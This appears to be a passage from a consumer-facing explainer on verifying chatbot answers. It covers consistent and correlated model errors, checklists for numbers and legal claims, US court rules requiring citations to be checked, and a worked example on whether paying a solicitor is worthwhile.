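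Asking a chatbot the same question several times reveals errors that vary between answers, but not those it makes every time, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls self-consistent errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites results for a method that looks for differences in meaning between repeated answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied and 0.46 at detecting self-consistent ones. The same paper found that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent, so agreement between repeated answers may be less reassuring when the chatbot reasons first.

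Checking an answer with a different chatbot catches only some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same wrong answer, especially when they came from the same company or were both highly accurate.

### Checking a quantity

- Find out what the number counts. A kitchen price may or may not include VAT, fitting and appliances. ChatGPT gave Jenkin one "typical" rate for fixed-term bonds and fixed-term ISAs, which are different kinds of account.
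- Find out its date. ChatGPT also told Jenkin that a savings account paid 4.5% when it was paying 3.75%. On £25,000, the difference is £187.50 a year.
- Name the place, and look for a local figure. A national average is a poor guide to one town's prices.
- Ask for a range, and assume that it is too narrow, as models' ranges usually were in accuracy tests.
- Recompute the total from the separate items. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* recommends the chatbot's data analysis tool for accurate calculations, but correct addition won't reveal a missing item.

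### Checking a legal answer

- State the country, and the state or region if it has its own rules. Then confirm that the law in the answer applies there.
- Check that the law is in force now and was in force on the date that matters, such as the day of signing.
- Search the text for exceptions, using words such as "unless", "except" and "does not apply".
- For a deadline, find both its length and the event that starts it. If the start is unclear, work to the earliest possible date.
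- Open every source the chatbot cites and find the passage that supports its claim.

Checking a chatbot's citations matters most when it has not searched the web. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access and found that only about half of the laws the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong law or did not exist. An answer that sounds relevant still needs checking, because answers that scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness.

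A source needs to be read as well as found, because a real case may not contain the quotation or ruling that the chatbot attributes to it. An invented case may also turn up in a search. UNC Law Library recounts that when a judge attached the fictitious *Varghese* decision to his 2023 ruling as a warning, both major US legal databases briefly added its full text to their collections. Anyone who only searched for the name during those few days would have concluded that the case was real.

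### What courts now require

Some US courts formally require people to check the citations in their filings. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court document in Florida confirms that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. The rule also applies to people without lawyers, and penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Connecticut has a similar requirement that also covers evidence produced by AI, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

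On 20 November 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, announced its own rule on checking AI output. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, if they violate the rule, the court can ignore the affected argument, dismiss the appeal or impose a financial penalty. Even before announcing the rule, in December 2025, the court rejected an appeal on its merits and gave the litigant's misuse of AI as an alternative reason to dismiss it (Tenth Circuit, 2025).

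Other courts are undecided or see no need for a new rule. *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (Couloumbis, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania is still considering one. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad as You Think* notes that the Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate, then dropped it. A judge in the Eastern District of Oklahoma treats the duty as part of an existing federal rule, under which anyone who files a document certifies that they made reasonable inquiries.

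Some judges also want to know about the AI itself. The Western District of Oklahoma's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* makes people name the tool they used. Florida's rule applies whether or not anyone used AI, so it is simpler and covers citations that a person got wrong. But people can sign a certificate without checking anything. The Southern District of New York's *Model Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) makes that harder by having people describe the steps they took.

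It is too early to tell whether these rules work. Henderson reports that cases involving fabricated citations have fallen this year, and Charlotin attributes the decline to greater awareness and better models. But Charlotin's database grew about as fast between April and October 2026 as in the previous six months.

### What chatbot makers tell users

OpenAI's help page advises people to use ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source" and to verify quotes, data, technical information and references. It warns that ChatGPT may express high confidence in a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* adds that users should open the links. In The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, OpenAI executive Nick Turley says the company will keep advising people to double-check until ChatGPT is provably more reliable than human experts in every field.

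This advice is sound but much less specific than the court rules, under which a person filing a document in Florida knows exactly what to check and what may happen if they don't. ChatGPT users have to work out for themselves which information is "important", and they bear the consequences of any mistake.

### When to pay a professional

The homeowner now knows that he is overpaying by £2,000, but not whether the made-to-measure exception covers his kitchen. If he cancels anyway, he saves £2,000 but has a 60% chance of losing his £3,000 deposit, which leaves him £200 better off on average. If a solicitor could tell him for certain, he would cancel only if he had the right, and would be £800 better off on average (0.4 × £2,000). The advice is worth up to the difference, £600, so he should pay a solicitor who charges £250 but not one who charges £700.

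Real advice is less certain than that, so it is worth less. But a solicitor may notice something the client never thought to ask about, such as a missing cancellation notice. Paying for advice is most clearly worthwhile when someone could lose their home, health, liberty or right to stay in a country through a mistake, or when a court deadline is close.

People who cannot afford a professional have other options. In the UK, Citizens Advice helps with consumer problems for free, and many US courts have self-help centres. Public advice bodies publish plain explanations, such as ECC Netherlands' *Cooling-off period for 'customised' products* (2020), which covers the Möbel Kraft case. A chatbot can help someone prepare for a short free appointment by putting the events in order and listing questions to ask.

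The homeowner can also write to the kitchen firm before the deadline, without cancelling, and ask whether it accepts that he has a right to cancel and would return his deposit. The firm has a reason to say no, so a no would prove little, but a written yes would remove most of the risk. In the same letter he can mention the two lower quotes and ask for a better price, whether or not he has a right to cancel.
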